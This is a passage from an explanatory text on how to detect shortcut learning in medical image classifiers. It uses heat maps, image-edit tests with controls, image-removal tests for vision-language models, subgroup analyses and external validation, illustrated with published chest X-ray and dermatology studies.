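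Kapishnikov's team had reported that XRAI passed a similar test on everyday photographs. The two results may differ because of the images or the threshold for passing. Arun's team required the random network's map to differ from the original map as much as two patients' maps differ from each other, and chest X-rays look rather alike.

### Bright areas that the model does not use

The formula suggests why integrated gradients can fail the test with random numbers. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the pixel's brightness, so the picture itself goes into the map whatever the gradients are. A noticeable mark could then show up even if the model doesn't use it.

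In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with models whose behavior they knew. They trained some networks on images where a hospital tag appeared only on one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to images the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the tagged class. They compared networks where more than 85% switched with normal networks where fewer than 10% did.

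They then gave both kinds of network tagged images and measured how closely each heat map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A value of 1 would mean an identical picture. These are the results for integrated gradients:

| Images | Network that relies on the tag | Network that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog photographs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

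The heat maps help somewhat to tell the two networks apart on the hand X-rays. They are nearly useless for this on the dog photographs, because the tag lights up about as much for a network that doesn't use it as for one that does.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, examined the same problem with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the collection, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In a second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help distinguish them. A third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar images, but 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

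The researchers tried five attribution methods, including integrated gradients but not XRAI or Grad-CAM. On watermarked test images, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, whichever version the network was trained on. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, and whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2% or 3%. The importance of the watermarked area was even higher for networks trained without watermarks.

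They also reversed the number code, so that black was 1 and white was 0. This does not change the picture, and the networks performed about as well as before. But in networks trained with watermarks, integrated gradients now gave less importance to an area when a watermark covered it. A method that mainly reflected what the network had learned should not depend so heavily on which colour is coded as zero.

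One objection is that Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of the attributions. A network that has learned "watermark means dog" should give the watermark positive attribution for the answer "dog", while a network that merely reacts to the watermark might give it a mix of positive and negative values. The 2019 work on drawing attributions warned that maps from very different networks can look alike once the sign is removed. But many published heat maps also ignore the sign, so the result applies to the pictures people commonly look at.

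The result also weakens the whitepaper's version of the pen-mark case, where the heat map is the only evidence that the model used the ink. But if the marks were as faint as they are in the O'Reilly account, the pixels are less likely to be red just because the marks stood out.

### Can people find a shortcut they do not suspect?

Someone auditing a model doesn't know in advance that a hospital tag is the problem. Adebayo's team simulated this by comparing heat maps from the two kinds of network on images without the tag. They concluded that the maps gave no usable warning. The integrated gradients maps were only weakly alike, with similarities between 0.35 and 0.39, but an auditor with a single model has no normal one to compare it with, and nothing in a map of an untagged hand would suggest a tag.

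The same applies to pen marks. In the earlier log-odds example, the absence of a mark lowered a patient's score by 2.25, but a heat map of that patient's X-ray has no ink to highlight. A team that makes heat maps only from unmarked X-rays could miss the shortcut.

Adebayo's team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without one type of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use. Only some knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal.

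For models that relied on such a signal, the median rating without any explanation was 4. With heat maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. The only median below 3 was a 2, from participants who had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept, such as a tag, that the user defines with examples. Radiologists might do better with X-rays because they know what ought to matter, but the study didn't test that.

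*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the conclusion is, arguing that some explanations may work even when the signal is unknown. In Adebayo's results, the methods located a visible tag or stripe fairly well when the researchers knew to look for it, but struggled with a blurred background even then. Differences in sharpness between scanners would probably be at least as hard to find this way.

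### A procedure for looking at heat maps

Given these results, one striking map shows little, and a team should decide how to look before it starts.

A review should first sample heat maps from four groups, covering right and wrong predictions for both ill and healthy patients. It should include correct predictions because a shortcut often produces them. In the invented collection used earlier, 18 of every 22 marked images belong to ill patients, so a model that relies on the marks gets those 18 right, and a reviewer who studies only the errors never sees them. By the same calculation as for browsing the images, 60 maps from each group are enough to catch an artefact that stands out on 5% of them.

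Before opening any heat maps, the team should write down what they would consider suspicious. For pneumonia, that might be any highlighted text, or a strip outside the body with more than twice its share of attribution. Otherwise, a chest X-ray has so many edges and shadows that people can find a medical reason for almost any highlighted patch after seeing it. The list should depend on the disease, since highlighting over the heart is reasonable for an enlarged heart but odd for a collapsed lung.

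The team then adds up the attribution inside and outside the relevant anatomy and compares each total with the area it covers. If the strip outside the body covers 15% of the image and holds 30% of the attribution, it has twice its share. Calculating the totals with both signed and absolute values helps, because positive and negative attributions on either side of an edge can cancel. These totals work best for artefacts in a fixed place, such as side markers. Radiologists often draw on the lung itself, and attribution to that ink is counted as attribution to the anatomy, so someone still has to look at individual images beside their maps.

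Finally, the team replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and repeats the calculation. If the strip still has twice its share, the first result is weak evidence of what the model learned.

### Comparing three models over a whole test set

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test called OSCAR. It uses the model under examination, a model that predicts the suspected attribute, and a baseline model that learns the diagnosis from data in which the attribute and the diagnosis are unrelated. For each model, OSCAR divides every heat map into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It then calculates how closely the examined model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's,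 after removing what each shares with the baseline model's ranking. This partial correlation is near 0 if the two rankings have nothing further in common and near 1 if they agree closely.

In a test on CheXpert, the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was the patient's sex. The researchers chose 10,000 training images so that all but 25 of the patients with fluid were women and all but 25 of those without it were men. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network design and the method of dividing the image. They fell towards zero as the researchers added more of these exceptions to the training data, as a measure of shortcut use should.

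Subtracting the baseline model's ranking should also remove some of the effect that Clark's team found, because a conspicuous structure would receive high attribution in all three models. But OSCAR can only test for a shortcut that someone already suspects. It needs a label for the suspected attribute on every training image and enough data to train a balanced model. A team that had recorded which X-rays had pen marks would have the labels, but could also use them to score the model separately on marked and unmarked images. OSCAR also assumes that regions correspond from one image to the next, so it suits a side marker better than ink that may be anywhere.

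### How much a suspicious or a clean map is worth

Heat maps are worth making because they revealed the pen marks. Nobody had noticed the marks, so a count of known artefacts would have missed them. A heat map is quick to make, requires no list of suspected artefacts and shows people where to look in a particular image. Investigating a false alarm takes perhaps an afternoon.

The main argument against heat maps is that they can look fine when the model is relying on a shortcut. People retell the cases where a map exposed a shortcut, but nobody writes up the cases where the map highlighted the lung while the model was using the scanner's contrast. Experiments with planted shortcuts avoid this bias, and in them the maps did little to help people notice a shortcut they didn't already suspect.

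These positions are compatible if a heat map is used only to raise suspicions. If the map highlights a pen mark, the developer has reason to edit the mark out and measure how far the score falls. Tests of this kind are still needed when the map looks clean, because a clean map alone doesn't rule out any shortcut.

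## Editing images to test what the model relies on

An image edit test changes one thing in an image and measures how the model's output changes. If a team erases a pen mark from an X-ray and the pneumonia score drops, the mark probably contributed to the score, because the patient and the rest of the picture are the same. The test runs on the finished model, so it can show what that model uses, while training a new model on masked images, as in the audits described earlier, shows only what a model could learn from the data.

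### The test for pen marks, step by step

The team needs marked and unmarked images that the model did not train on, and the threshold that the hospital will use.

1. Erase the mark from each marked image and fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue.
2. On a second copy of the same image, erase and refill a patch of the same size and shape where there is no ink. This control edit shows how much the model reacts to editing in general.
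3. Copy real pen strokes onto the unmarked images. As a control, paste pieces of ordinary tissue of the same size onto second copies.
4. Run the model on every version and, for each image, subtract the original output from the edited one. Log-odds are best for this, because probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly move even when the evidence changes a lot.
5. Count how many decisions flip, meaning that the score crosses the threshold, and in which direction.

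Comparing each image with its own edited copy removes the differences between patients, which are often much larger than the effect of a mark.

In an invented example, the team has 200 marked images, 164 from ill patients and 36 from healthy ones, and 200 unmarked images.

| Edit | Median change in log-odds | Decisions that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the pen mark | −3.1 | 96 of 200 |
| Erase a patch without ink | −0.1 | 6 of 200 |
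| Add a pen mark | +2.8 | 70 of 200 |
| Add a patch of tissue | +0.1 | 4 of 200 |

Suppose the model's prediction flips under both the real edit and the control for 4 of the 200 marked images. Then it flips only when the ink is removed for 92 images, and only under the control for 2. If the model reacted to both edits alike, these 94 images would split about evenly. The difference is 90 out of 200 images, or 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38 to 52.

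All 96 flips in the example go from "ill" to "healthy", and 88 of them are for patients who are ill. The model flags 158 of the 164 ill patients with the ink present and 70 without it, so its sensitivity drops from 96% to 43%. A hospital would want to know the 43% figure, but it describes only patients whose X-rays a radiologist chose to mark, and their disease may be easier to see than other patients'.

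If erasing the ink flipped 7 decisions and the control edit flipped 6, the team could conclude that the model makes little use of the marks, even though the ink is still in its training data.

### COVID-19 models and side markers

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used such edits to test chest X-ray models. They trained networks the way several published COVID-19 detectors were trained, using two X-ray collections that their 2020 preprint describes in detail.

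The first collection was designed to resemble the data used for the published detectors. It combined ChestX-ray14, which came from one American hospital and had no COVID-19 cases, with 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites. Every COVID-19 case came from the journals and websites, and nearly every other image came from the hospital. A network could therefore score very well by recognising where an image came from.

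The second collection had 96,270 X-rays from PadChest and 1,596 from patients with COVID-19 in the same region of Spain. The beam entered from the front in 58% of the COVID-19 images and only 5% of the others, so a model could use the projection to help predict the label, even though this collection had looked safer. The formula used earlier for counting artefacts gives an AUC of 0.77 for a rule that uses only the projection.

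| Training data | AUC on held-out images from the same collection | AUC on the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Second collection | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues say the model lost half its performance in the first drop, evidently meaning that its margin over chance shrank from 0.49 to 0.26. They had kept each patient's images in a single set, so the high internal scores can't be explained by the same patients appearing in more than one set. Neither using simpler models nor counting a Spanish patient as positive only when a radiologist had also seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray closed the gap.

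Heat maps had highlighted the side markers, the letters that show left or right, which differed in style between the sources. The researchers swapped the markers between one COVID-19 image and one image without COVID-19. The model's log-odds for COVID-19 fell from 10.00 to 4.37 on the first image and rose from −13.86 to −0.01 on the second. That rise took the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%.

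As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their p-values, none of these swaps lowered the COVID-19 image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the other image's score more.

They also tested the position of the shoulders, which tended to reach the top border in COVID-19 images and sit slightly lower in the others. When they moved the shoulders and collarbones of an image without COVID-19 into its top corners, the model's output rose from −11.24 to −4.77. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches moved to the same corners had a larger effect.

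None of these three edits would have flipped a decision at a threshold of 50%. The COVID-19 image still had a predicted probability of almost 99% after the swap, and the others stayed below 50%, one only slightly. A team that counted only flips would have recorded no effect, so teams should also report the change in log-odds.

Each p-value compares the marker or the shoulders with other places in the same image, so it doesn't measure how often the model relies on them across a test set. Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only over many. The 200-image design above would estimate how often the model relies on these features.

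DeGrave and colleagues also edited images to check their heat maps. In 100 images that the model had classed as negative, they took the 10% of pixels with the largest attributions and replaced them with the matching pixels from an average COVID-19 image. This changed the model's output more than replacing the same number of random pixels did, so the highlighted pixels did matter to the output in these models.

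The researchers then automated the editing by training a pair of networks, called a CycleGAN, to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble the COVID-19 images, and the reverse. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the edited images to their new class. Because all these features changed at once, the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the lungs and how much from the markers.

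The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. About half of that performance disappeared on the other collection, and some of the rest could come from cues present in both, such as the patient's position. The second point is weaker than the first, because nobody measured how much of the remaining 0.26 came from position. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent.

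### Ink on the skin around moles

The closest measured parallel to the pen marks comes from dermatology, where doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with a violet surgical marker before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested how this ink affected a network that European regulators had approved as a medical device. The network was trained on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin growths.

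The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas and 107 benign, before and after drawing on the skin. They also cropped the ink out of the marked photographs.

| Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Benign moles flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

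(The counts of benign moles follow from the specificities.)

Ink around the same 107 benign moles therefore produced 41 more false alarms. The AUC fell by less than 0.05 because the ink also raised the scores of melanomas, which left much of the ranking unchanged. As in the earlier log-odds example, a reader who saw only the AUC would have missed most of the increase in false alarms.

The great strength of this experiment is that the researchers made the edit with real ink, so no software could have left traces in the pixels or altered the mole. The cropped photographs are harder to interpret. If cropping had only undone the effect of the ink, specificity would have returned to about 84%, but it rose to 97%. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and makes the mole fill more of the picture, and one or both of these changes evidently helped the network. The fair way to measure the ink's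 effect is therefore to compare the first two rows.

As a possible explanation, Winkler and colleagues suggest that melanomas in the training photographs had ink around them more often than benign moles did, but they had not counted how often this occurred.

The pen-mark model would probably make the opposite error and miss patients whose X-rays have no ink. The skin experiment shows that a drawn mark can change many of a finished medical product's decisions, but its 38-point drop in specificity is not an estimate of how much sensitivity an X-ray model would lose.

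### Adding a disease with an image generator

Ordinary editing software can erase a pen stroke, but adding a convincing lung tumour or making an enlarged heart look normal requires a program trained on X-rays. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two existing image generators. The user supplies an X-ray and a short description, such as "right upper lobe mass". The program adds random noise to the X-ray, then removes the noise step by step while steering the picture towards the description. More noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original X-ray.

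A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic. Six of the eight requested findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images made to show them. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared less reliably. In the 2025 preprint, they acknowledged that the readers had seen no real X-rays for comparison, so their ratings might be too generous. For the published version, the researchers mixed real and edited images, and the readers still found 97% of the edited ones realistic.

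The researchers then tested four chest X-ray models that each score several diseases: two versions of TorchXRayVision, one trained on ChestX-ray14 and one on many collections, and the larger models ElixrB and Ark+. For each patient they used one X-ray without findings and six edited copies, each with one disease added. A model that recognised each disease separately would raise only the score for the added disease. In all four models, adding one disease also changed the scores for the others. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points.

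Cooke and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another. But part of the effect could be correct diagnosis, because their readers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images where the program had been told to add something else, and in 92% of those meant to show oedema (fluid in the lungs). Correct diagnosis can't easily explain why adding oedema also raised the score for hernia. A helpful control would be to pass each X-ray through the same program without requesting a disease, since any change in the scores would then come from the processing.

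The team also trained a new model on ChestX-ray14 images and edited copies of them. The table compares this model with the TorchXRayVision model trained only on real images from the same collection.

| Disease | ChestX-ray14: real only | ChestX-ray14: real and edited | PadChest: real only | PadChest: real and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
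| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The AUC rose for every disease on ChestX-ray14 and for five of six on PadChest, though most of the gains there were small. Removing shortcuts may not explain all of the improvement. The generator was trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, so the edited images also added information that the comparison model never had.

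Training on edited images also introduced a new error. Each edited copy was meant to have exactly one disease, and the new model tended to give other diseases low scores when one was present. In effect, it had learned that diseases exclude one another, although hospital patients can have several at once.

### Letting the generator find the cue

With RoentMod, the user has to decide what to change, but Google's StylEx method can suggest cues nobody has thought of. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes how it works. Developers freeze the classifier and train an image generator to reproduce each input so closely that the classifier gives the copy the same score. The generator has many internal settings, each controlling a visible property. A program changes one setting at a time, keeps those that move the classifier's score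 most, and shows people the resulting pictures. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and other experts then discusses what each property might mean.

The researchers first checked that the method found signs they already knew about. For a model that detected cataracts, the method produced the spoke-shaped opacities that doctors look for.

The method identified eyeliner as a property linked to the predictions of a model that estimated haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, from photographs of the eye. The model predicted lower values when eyeliner was thicker and denser. Women wear make-up more often than men and tend to have less haemoglobin, so eyeliner probably served as a clue to sex. For another model, which predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, one of the properties was the position of the collarbones. That position also changes with the direction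 of the X-ray beam, and the team confirmed that the mix of beam directions differed by race in its data.

Google's researchers present these findings as hypotheses, not proof of cause, because the generator may change several things at once and the panel can name only the changes it sees. The effect of eyeliner would be easy to test as Winkler's team tested ink, by photographing the same people with and without it.

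### Taking the image away

The simplest edit is to remove the image. This is uninformative for a model that receives only an image, since every patient would get the same prediction. It is useful for vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. The question, the patient's history or the list of possible answers may reveal the diagnosis, in which case a high score is weak evidence that the model can read an X-ray.

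*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combined a short case history with one or more images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
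| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

A good doctor could answer some of these questions from the history alone, so these scores don't prove that the models used an illegitimate cue. The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing would give 20%. Without the image, GPT-5 and o3 each scored 37.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.1% and o4-mini 33.7%. GPT-4o usually declined to answer, which is the better response when the image is missing, so it scored only 3.4%.

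The wrong options seem to have helped GPT-5 answer without the image. When the researchers replaced all four with answers from unrelated questions, its score without the image fell to 20%. Many of the questions are online, so some may also have been in the models' training data, which would be train-test contamination.

Other tests found large differences between models and between sets of questions. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in 60 questions from Italian medical exams with blank ones. GPT-4o's score fell by 27.9 percentage points, but the scores of GPT-5-mini and versions of Gemini and Claude fell by only 2.4 to 8.5 points. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model given extra training on text alone scored 63% on a set of radiology questions and still scored 51% with blank images. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions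 about CT and MRI scans, the scores of GPT-5, InternVL3.5-14B and MedGemma-4B fell close to chance without the images, so careful question writing can evidently remove most of the textual clues.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

A model's score without the image depends partly on its default response. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave several models random noise in place of X-rays and asked whether a given disease was present. The three models that normally used the image answered "no" whenever they answered at all. They therefore kept their correct "no" answers but lost every correct "yes", so the drop in accuracy depended on how many questions had "no" as the right answer.

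The researchers' main test avoided this by swapping in a real X-ray from another patient and keeping the question the same. In one version, the new patient had a different label for the disease the question asked about, so a correct answer should change. In the control, the new patient had the same label, so the answer should stay the same. The table shows how many of each system's originally correct answers changed.

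| System | New patient has the opposite label | New patient has the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 59.5% | 17.7% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed, so those changes had little to do with the disease. Without the same-label control, its 15% result might have been mistaken for weak but real use of the image.

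The team also tested two language models without giving them the images, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B. MedGemma-27B-text was right on 55.3% of the 2,297 questions it answered, a higher share than LLaVA-Med-7B or Mistral-Small-4-119B. On a subset where every disease asked about was present, it reached 91.8%, mostly because it usually says "yes". A subset like this can't distinguish a model that reads X-rays from one that agrees with the question.

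Replacing an X-ray with another patient's shows whether the model uses the image, but not which part of it. A model that relied only on pen marks would pass if the replacement X-rays of ill patients had marks and those of healthy patients did not. To check whether the model relies on the marks, the team still has to edit the marks themselves.

### How an edit can mislead

Every edit changes more than intended, and the control edit corrects for only some of this. If the filling software slightly blurs the tissue under the ink, it will also blur the control patch, so subtracting the control effect from the ink effect removes most of the problem. This works only if both patches are edited the same way and cover similar tissue. A control patch in the black corner of an X-ray is a poor match for a pen stroke on the lung. A few randomly placed control patches may also overlap the ink, which makes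 the control effect look larger than it is.

The harder problem is that ink hides what lies under it, so the software has to generate replacement pixels, and a program trained mainly on healthy lungs will tend to generate healthy tissue. If a radiologist drew a circle tightly around a small tumour, a careless erasure could also remove the tumour's edge. The model's score would then fall because part of the tumour was missing, and the team would wrongly blame the ink. A radiologist who compares the original and edited images without knowing the model's scores can reject such cases. Better still, if the hospital has kept the film, someone can wipe off the grease pencil and scan the film again.

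Adding marks to clean images avoids most of this, since a thin stroke covers little tissue. But real marks sit next to something suspicious, so a stroke on a healthy lung might be unlike anything in the training data. If the model has learned to detect disease only near ink, adding the stroke might not change its output. The team should therefore place some strokes around visible disease and others elsewhere. If adding and erasing marks give conflicting results, the team should look at the individual images.

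Generated edits are the hardest to check because the program redraws the whole picture. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their edited X-rays may contain changes that people can't see. A classifier may still react to them, as the earlier experiments on contrast and sharpness suggest. Comparing the edited image with the original pixel by pixel at least shows whether anything changed far from the disease being edited.

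An edit can also have little effect because another cue carries the same information. If a hospital's marked films also have a handwritten date in the corner, the model may be so confident that erasing either the marks or the date changes no decisions, although erasing both would change many. A team that finds two artefacts on the same images should test them separately and together.

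## Testing on subgroups and at other hospitals

A subgroup test avoids the problems of editing images because it uses unedited ones. The team sorts them by whether they contain a given artefact and scores the model separately on each group.

### How a good average can hide a bad subgroup

Suppose that 80% of the collapsed lungs in a test set have a chest drain, and that the model separates these from the healthy cases with an AUC of 0.95. The other 20% have no drain, and their AUC against the same healthy cases is 0.70. (The numbers are invented.) Since the AUC compares random pairs of ill and healthy cases, and four in five of the ill ones have a drain, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

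0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90.

A paper would report the AUC of 0.90. But doctors have already found and treated the patients with drains. An emergency department would want the tool for untreated patients, for whom the AUC is only 0.70.

### Chest drains in two public collections

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in a copy of CheXNet trained on ChestX-ray14, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then checked every collapsed lung in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them.

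Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with new models trained on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford. Two data science students with no experience of medical images learned what drains look like and independently labelled the CheXpert images. They discussed their disagreements and discarded any image they couldn't agree on. For a second test on NIH images, the researchers used Oakden-Rayner's labels.

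| Test | All collapsed lungs | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner: trained and tested on NIH | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez: trained and tested on CheXpert | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez: trained on CheXpert, tested on NIH | 0.744 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

Jiménez-Sánchez's team calculated each AUC from 300 X-rays of collapsed lungs and 300 other X-rays. In the first column, half of the collapsed lungs had drains, and the scores fit the weighted average closely. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't state the number of cases, and their scores don't fit the average. With drains in 80% of cases, 0.94 and 0.77 should average 0.91, not 0.87. They may have scored the subgroups against different sets of negative images, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

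They also report that 90% of the model's positive predictions were correct in the group with drains and 60% in the group without. Much of this difference could come from the sizes of the groups. If the same false positives are counted in both groups, the smaller group will have a lower percentage even when the model detects both kinds of case equally well. With four times as many cases in the group with drains, 90% in that group would correspond to about 69% in the other. The AUCs are better evidence because they don't depend on group size.

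When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues increased the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images, the AUC rose in both groups, but the gap between them on CheXpert narrowed only from 0.104 to 0.080.

These gaps don't prove that the models detected drains. Doctors may drain large collapses, which are easier to see, and leave small ones alone. Separating the two explanations requires X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung, for instance from patients whose lung has re-expanded. High scores for those patients would be good evidence that the model relies on the drain. The 2022 tests couldn't provide this evidence because none of their negative images had a drain. A hospital choosing a tool for untreated patients can still use the result, because performance without drains is low whatever the reason.

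The same four groups can be used to test for pen marks. In the invented collection used earlier, 10,000 test images would include 1,800 marked and 200 unmarked images from ill patients, and 400 marked and 7,600 unmarked images from healthy ones. The model will receive unmarked images in use, so the relevant AUC is the one calculated on the 200 unmarked images from ill patients and the 7,600 from healthy ones. The 200 may be unusually difficult, though, since a radiologist looked at them and drew nothing. If radiologists who see the same images without the reports also do badly, the missing marks don't fully explain a low AUC.

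### When the subgroup is small

Two hundred ill patients are plenty for a subgroup test, but real subgroups are often much smaller. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested a tool on 940 adults at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Only 21 had a visible collapsed lung, an average of about five per hospital. The tool's sensitivity for collapsed lung was 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 97%, and the researchers treated the differences between hospitals as exploratory.

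*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes an even smaller group. Among 346 chest X-rays from an emergency department, four showed a collapsed lung, and the AI found three. The interval around that 75% runs from roughly 30% to 95%. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, was 99.7%, but a program that never flagged anyone would have reached 98.8% because the condition was so rare.

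To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a team needs around 140 ill patients in the subgroup. Unmarked images of ill patients make up 2% of the invented collection, so a random sample would have to include about 7,000 images. It takes less work to search for the rare cases, as the two students did when they kept labelling until they had 300 collapsed lungs with drains.

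If a model does equally well on 20 subgroups, about one of them will still appear to differ by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The team should therefore name the important subgroups before testing and retest any surprising result on new images. Subgroups also overlap, so a gap in one may reflect a difference in another. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that a mammography model was more likely to miss abnormalities that appeared as architectural distortion (breast tissue pulled out of its normal shape), even after accounting for breast density, race and age.

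### Subgroups that nobody has recorded

A team can sort images by an artefact only if someone has labelled it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which medical models fail often don't match the metadata developers have.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find such groups automatically. They took the network's internal description of each collapsed-lung image, just before its final output, and used a standard program to group images with similar descriptions into clusters. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster where the model made many errors and 84% in one where it made few. Someone looking through the two sets of images would probably notice the difference. The same method failed on bone X-rays from MURA. The model did much better on images with metal implants than on others, but implants were about equally common in both clusters.

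*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises an objection to this kind of clustering. Training encourages a network to discard variation that doesn't help with the task, so its internal description may no longer contain the property that distinguishes the failures. This is less of a worry for shortcuts, because the network has to represent a shortcut to use it. Clustering is therefore better suited to finding drains or ink than to finding, say, a slight blur that makes tumours harder to see.

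### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In external validation, a team scores the finished model on data from another hospital or source. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems:

| Source | X-rays | Patients | X-rays labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
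| NIH | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, keeping each patient's images in a single set. They used the Indiana images only for testing.

| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC at Indiana |
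|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources, but 0.815 at Indiana. On the two sources separately, its AUC was 0.733 and 0.805. An average of those two numbers can't be 0.931, so the higher combined AUC must come from pairs in which the ill patient and the healthy patient were at different hospitals.

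Judging by the two pneumonia rates, nearly three quarters of all ill–healthy pairs in the joint test set consist of an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. A model that recognises the hospital can rank every such pair correctly without using any information from the lungs. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that only ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, and its AUC was 0.861. To reach an AUC of 0.931, the network must have ranked nearly all of these cross-hospital pairs correctly.

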